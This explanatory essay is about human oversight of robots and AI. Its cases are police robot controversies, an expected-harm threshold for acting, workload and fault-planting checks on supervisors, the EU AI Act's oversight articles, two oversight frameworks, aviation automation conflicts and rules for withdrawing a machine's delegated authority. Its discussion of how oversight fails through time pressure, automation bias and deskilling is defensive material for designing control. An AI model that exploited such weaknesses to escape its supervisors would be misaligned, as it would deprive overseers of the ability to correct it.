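Factory robot standards are of little use to police. Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), for example, excludes law enforcement and military uses. Rules for police robots have mostly come after particular controversies.

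On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of explosive and detonated it, killing him. The police chief approved the plan, and officers steered the robot and set off the charge. Humans made every decision, so the case fully satisfies the presumption that such decisions should stay with people.

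Police are usually allowed to kill to stop an immediate threat to life, and a robot reduces that threat by keeping officers at a distance. This could let them wait longer, or make it easier for them to kill someone they might have captured. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't determine which happens, so police also need rules on when they may use force.

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was adequate. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it. A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself, banning lethal use for the time being and sending the question back to a committee. California law already required local politicians to approve a policy for such equipment, which is why the vote happened in public.

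Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, proposed a Taser-armed drone in June 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Human operators would have decided when to fire. Most of Axon's ethics board had opposed even a limited trial, and nine of its 12 members resigned over the announcement. The company then paused the project.

Rules still vary from place to place. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but not "less lethal" ones. In more ordinary deployments, police use a robot to observe rather than to use force. In March 2024, police in Massachusetts sent a four-legged robot into a house where a man had barricaded himself, and he shot the robot instead of an officer.

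### Why "non-lethal" force can kill

A Taser fires two darts and sends pulses of current between them that lock the muscles. The person falls, unable to put out their hands, and may hit their head on a kerb or go over a balcony. The current can also disturb the heart's rhythm or ignite petrol on clothing. In 2017 Reuters counted more than 1,000 deaths in the United States after police used Tasers, and coroners had listed the weapon as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of them. Most people survive a Taser, and drugs, illness or other force played a part in many of the deaths Reuters counted, but someone who fires one cannot know beforehand whether the person will survive.

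The word "non-lethal" describes what the user intends. A robot would have to judge whether a person is dangerous and whether they are standing on stairs, pregnant, ill or too confused to obey an order. A police officer can misjudge these things too, but she can ask the person a question, change her mind partway through and explain her decision afterwards.

### Stopping, cutting and using force

The difference between stopping a machine and using force on a person also appears in the arithmetic. If p is the chance that action is needed, W the harm of acting wrongly and M the harm of wrongly holding back, acting does less expected harm when

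p > W / (W + M)

The harms below are invented, except that the first row repeats the warehouse example's values.

| Action | Harm of acting wrongly | Harm of wrongly holding back | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a robot near a worker | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Cutting a tube instead of asking the surgeon | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Firing a stun gun when officers could wait | 50 | 10 | 83% |
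| Firing a stun gun at a suspected school gunman | 50 | 500 | 9% |

A factory robot that stops when there is a 1% chance of danger will stop unnecessarily 99 times in 100, but it will still do less harm than one that carries on. It needs little information about the worker, and engineers can test it with dummies as often as they like. A surgical robot has to distinguish a 99.9% chance of being right from a 99% chance. By the rule of three, it would have to make about 3,000 cuts without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below one in 1,000.

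The last row is the strongest case for an armed drone. If a gunman is killing children, more may die during any delay, so even a doubtful shot may be worth taking. But the calculation assumes that the drone can estimate the chance it has found the right person. In a corridor full of running people, the one holding a gun may be a plain-clothes officer, and the gunman can change clothes or hide in the crowd. Real cases are too rare to show how accurate the drone's estimates are. A human operator faces the same confusion, but may have a witness on the phone or an officer on the radio who knows where the gunman is.

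The three settings also differ in who suffers from a mistake. The factory's owner pays for most needless stops. A surgical patient has normally agreed to the operation and can ask what the robot will do, but a person whom police mistake for a gunman has not agreed to the robot's use. A police force could still let a robot stop, back away or lock its weapon without human approval, because doing so by mistake does not injure the person in front of it. It may, however, leave others exposed if the threat is real.

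## Designing supervision and withdrawing a delegation

Whoever assigns a decision also has to design the supervision, test it, and set out in advance what would change the assignment. A rule that a guard must approve every use of a stun gun gives little protection if she has three seconds to answer and loses her bonus for refusing. Letting a robot back away by itself is no longer safe if a software update makes it worse at detecting people behind it.

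### Checking that a person can really decide

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective supervisor from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The supervisor needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which a drunk or exhausted supervisor lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. An inspector visiting a control room could use five checks to look for these conditions.

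| Check | What the inspector does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Times guards as they assess recorded cases | The robot cannot safely wait that long |
| Independent information | Lists what the guard can see or hear that the robot's software does not use | She has only the robot's picture and its label |
| Competence | Has guards decide cases without the robot's advice | They do little better than chance |
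| Authority to refuse | Compares the pay and appraisals of guards who refuse often and seldom | Refusals need permission or count against a target |
| Workload | Counts requests in the busiest hour | Each request gets less time than a proper check takes |

A guard can have formal authority to refuse an AI's proposal and still be penalised for using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. A company can protect its guards by making a refusal final for that occasion and never disciplining anyone for an honest mistake. A guard who keeps refusing correct proposals may still need more training.

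The first step in checking the workload is to divide the time available by the number of requests. A guard who receives 120 requests an hour has 30 seconds for each, if she does nothing else. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, she can handle at most 40 an hour, and even that is too many because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly 90 seconds, a guard with 30 requests an hour is busy three quarters of the time, but the average request waits 135 seconds before she starts on it. With 20 an hour, the average wait is 45 seconds, which may still be too long when a robot is standing in front of a stranger.

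In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. A control room could similarly send the guard fewer, harder cases if the robot has proved able to decide the easy ones.

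### Measuring what supervisors catch

A guard's overrides of the robot are the easiest thing to count, but their frequency is a poor measure of whether she helps. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong.

| | Overrides | Wrong proposals caught | Correct proposals overruled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Guard A | 50 | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Guard B | 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

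Guard A looks more vigilant but more than triples the number of wrong decisions. To tell the two guards apart, the company needs cases where it knows the right answer.

Planting faults is one way to measure how well supervisors catch them. In airport security, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A control room could show a guard a recorded scene in which a robot proposes to block a door while a man runs from smoke. Her answer must not reach a real robot, the test must disappear if a real request comes in, and the screen should show afterwards that it was a test so that she learns from it.

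If guards catch 40 of 50 planted faults, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 67% to 89%. A company that cites guard supervision when seeking permission for its robots to block doors should use the 67% figure, since the company bears the burden of proof.

Even that figure may be too high, because planting faults makes them more common and therefore easier to find. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Planted faults should therefore be rare. Continuing to plant them in everyday work may also keep guards more alert to real faults.

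The log should record what the guard saw, how long she took and why she decided as she did. She should give a reason for approving as well as for refusing, since a form that appears only after a refusal makes approval the quicker choice. If she records her own judgement before she sees the robot's label, the label influences it less. All this takes time, which the company has to allow for when it sets her workload.

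### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these checks a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
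- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

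Article 14 covers competence and the power to stop a machine fairly well, but it sets no maximum workload or minimum rate for catching errors, and it does not require information from outside the system. Making people aware of automation bias is also a weak measure, since telling students they must check made no difference in Skitka's experiment.

The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because Skitka's pairs of students, who watched the same instruments together, did no better than individuals.

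*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that human oversight particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider therefore cannot make up for a robot's inaccuracy by assigning a guard to oversee it.

None of these duties applies yet. Under an amendment made in 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published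 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard yet to test their oversight against.

Article 14 will also apply to fewer moving machines than its wording suggests. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly. Factory robots must instead meet the Machinery Regulation's rules for machines that learn. Cars were already in that part of the annex, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

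### Two frameworks for organising control

Calvert starts from everyone who can influence a machine, including people far from its operation. The framework places them at three levels. Closest to the machine are its user and any remote supervisor. Next come its designers, the people who train users, and the surroundings in which it works. Government, regulators and society are furthest away. Someone applying the framework to a patrol robot would:

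1. list the people, organisations and technical systems involved, and mark how close each is to the robot's operation
2. check whether the guard and the robot can control what happens, and how each improves with experience
3. find out how designers, trainers and regulators can change the robot or its rules
4. trace the chain of control from each person to the robot, check that person's knowledge and ability, and add a backup where the chain could break
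5. check whether the robot's behaviour responds to the reasons of the people concerned, and how evaluations lead to corrections

The fourth and fifth steps put the tracing and tracking conditions into practice. Nine principles support the procedure, including clear roles for person and machine, involvement of the people affected, and redundancy. Calvert counts a machine's learning from its own experience as a way to improve control, but this needs care in safety work because a robot's earlier test results may no longer apply once its behaviour changes.

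Gaube and colleagues, who developed their framework from a 2025 seminar, separate the task from the oversight of the task. They divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a guard stops a robot before it does harm. In systemic oversight, developers look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Five questions help to find out where this process fails:

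- Do the supervisors have the right information?
- Can they detect what matters in it?
- Do they interpret it correctly?
- Are they able to act?
- Is a suitable intervention available at that moment?

The first three questions distinguish accidents that might otherwise look alike. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information, the Uber driver in Tempe was not watching the road, and the officers on the *Vincennes* misread correct data. A louder alarm might have helped the Uber driver, but it would not have given the crew that shot down the Tornado the information they lacked.

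Neither framework has been shown to reduce harm. Calvert illustrates the procedure with medical AI but measures no results. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know, but the trial tested whether people could complete the template and did not compare errors before and after its use. The researchers define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the template's effectiveness by their own definition is still untested.

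A field study suggests that better interfaces can improve some parts of oversight work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections mattered. The researchers then made six changes to the software, including a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review and a way to share cases with one another. The filter made the work more stimulating, and tutors valued being able to share cases, but they still doubted whether their corrections had any effect.

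The study examined how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the AI's errors they caught. It still plausibly suggests that a control-room guard cannot improve if she never learns what happened after she refused a proposal. The evidence is better for some individual measures, such as the training that made Skitka's students less likely to follow wrong instructions.

### Who prevails in a disagreement

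Even a well-trained supervisor will sometimes disagree with the machine when there is no time to resolve the disagreement. Three cases from aviation show why designers have to decide beforehand whether the supervisor or the machine prevails, and why the answer can differ from case to case.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, while the cargo plane's system instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

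The planes would have avoided each other if the cargo plane had stayed level while the other crew obeyed the controller, or if both crews had obeyed their collision-avoidance systems. German investigators found that the rules on whether to follow the controller or the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the UN's aviation agency clarified that pilots must follow the system even if a controller orders the opposite. This is sensible because the two planes' systems coordinate their orders, whereas the controller did not know what they had ordered.

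The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem. Boeing had added software called MCAS that lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees on a Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The pilots, whose manuals did not mention MCAS, raised the nose more than 20 times with switches on their controls, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

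In March 2019 the same software activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut power to the motor that MCAS used, as Boeing's procedure required, but at high speed the forces on the tail made the backup hand wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The pilots on both flights could in principle override MCAS, but they could not keep it overridden. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can counter by pulling back.

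The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic system for avoiding the ground in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. It therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot who knew about the danger would already have acted. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness.

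An F-16 pilot who knows that the system is mistaken can override it and keep control. A disoriented pilot might also override it wrongly. An unconscious pilot cannot override it, so the override does not interfere in the cases where the system is most useful.

These cases support three rules for other machines. Everyone affected, including people elsewhere who may be giving orders, must know who prevails. Priority should go to the person or machine with the better current information about the particular danger. A person's override should last until that person cancels it, unless the designers have shown that the machine must prevail.

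Where one action is clearly safer, designers can let either the person or the machine trigger it. In the invented warehouse, the person missed two dangers in ten and the machine missed one. If either could stop the robot and their misses were independent, both would miss an average of only 0.2 dangers in ten, a harm of 100 units. With at most 320 needless stops, the total would be at most 420, compared with 800 for the machine alone. But if the person relied on the machine so much that she missed every danger it missed, the total could reach 820, slightly worse than the machine alone.

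This rule does not work where neither action is clearly safer. At Überlingen, climbing and descending were equally good choices, as long as one crew climbed and the other descended.

### When the machine decides

Suppose the security company has decided, based on a year of records, to let its thousand robots start following people without asking. Calvert describes a policy for weapons called "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to an operational box, and the same idea suits a patrol robot. The robot's box might be office corridors between ten in the evening and five in the morning, with good light, a working connection and a particular software version.

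The robot also needs a safe fallback for when it leaves those conditions or detects a fault. It could stop following, keep three metres away, leave every exit clear and alert a guard. The fallback should not depend on the component that may have failed. For instance, if its camera fails, the robot needs another sensor to detect whether it is blocking a door.

Guards should report near misses and complaints as well as injuries. The robots should record how often they follow people without any problem, because nobody can calculate an error rate without that number. Someone should also review a random sample of cases, because people may never complain about being wrongly followed.

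The company should write down before it starts which events will return the decision to the guards.

| Event | Immediate response | What would restore the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| A robot seriously injures someone or blocks an exit during an alarm | No robot may start following anyone without approval | A known cause, and a repair that outside engineers have tested |
| Reviewers find six or more wrong decisions in a monthly sample of 200 | Guards approve every case again | A new set of results within the agreed limit |
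| An update changes how robots recognise or follow people | Guards approve cases handled by the new version | Evidence from that version |
| A robot starts work in a different kind of building | Guards approve cases in that building | Evidence from that building |

The limit of six errors is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting real problems. If the robots wrongly follow someone in 1% of cases, a monthly sample of 200 will contain six or more errors by chance about once in five years. If the error rate rises to 4%, the test has an 81% chance of detecting the problem in the first month. Lowering the limit to five errors raises that chance to 90%, but causes a false alarm about every 19 months.

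Supervisors should review a serious injury immediately rather than wait for the next monthly sample. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a repair the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after a second crash, less than five months after the first. If the agency had decided beforehand to ground any airliner model that crashed while an automatic system was working against the crew's inputs, the second flight would probably not have taken off.

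Any guard should be able to stop a single robot. A named safety officer should be able to withdraw the delegation from the whole fleet without asking the vendor, and someone else should approve restoring it. Withdrawal can also be partial, as when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets.

Returning a decision to people can also do harm if the machine was deciding better than they would, as in the warehouse. A sensible first response to a fault there might be to slow the robots down, keep automatic stopping switched on and add a human observer.

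### Updates and wider use

Evidence about one version of a robot does not automatically apply to the next. The old results still count if an update changes only the colour of a warning light, but the company should start collecting evidence again if the update changes how the robot recognises people.

Engineers can shorten the wait by running the new version on recorded cases. If it agrees with the old version in 9,990 cases out of 10,000, people can examine the ten differences. Where the two agree, however, the new version repeats any mistakes the old one made, and a recording cannot show how a stranger would have reacted if the robot had moved differently. The company can next let the new version make proposals while guards decide, and then let it act in a few buildings. It should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

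Wider use should also come in stages. If one stage passes without a serious harm and the next has *k* times as many cases under the same conditions, the rule of three implies that up to about 3*k* people could suffer serious harm in the next stage. That is up to about six people if the number of cases doubles, and about 30 if it grows tenfold. A company that expands in small steps learns more slowly but exposes fewer people to a fault it has not yet found.

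### Keeping people able to take over

A plan to return a decision to people fails if they can no longer make it. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They cite a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. After AI had come into regular use, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that the loss of skill Bainbridge described in industrial plants can also occur in ordinary hospital work.

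The security company could protect against this by sending a random tenth of cases to its guards, without showing them what the robot would do. If each of a thousand robots follows three people a week, the guards would receive about 300 cases a week, or five each for 60 guards. The guards would stay in practice, and the company could keep comparing their decisions with the robots'. The extra delay would be tolerable when deciding whether to follow someone, but not for an emergency stop.

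Some decisions arise too rarely for this to work. Guards who might have to take over during a fire need regular drills, including some in which the robot gives the wrong advice. New guards need to learn the job without the robot first, because people who have only watched a machine have no earlier skill to fall back on.
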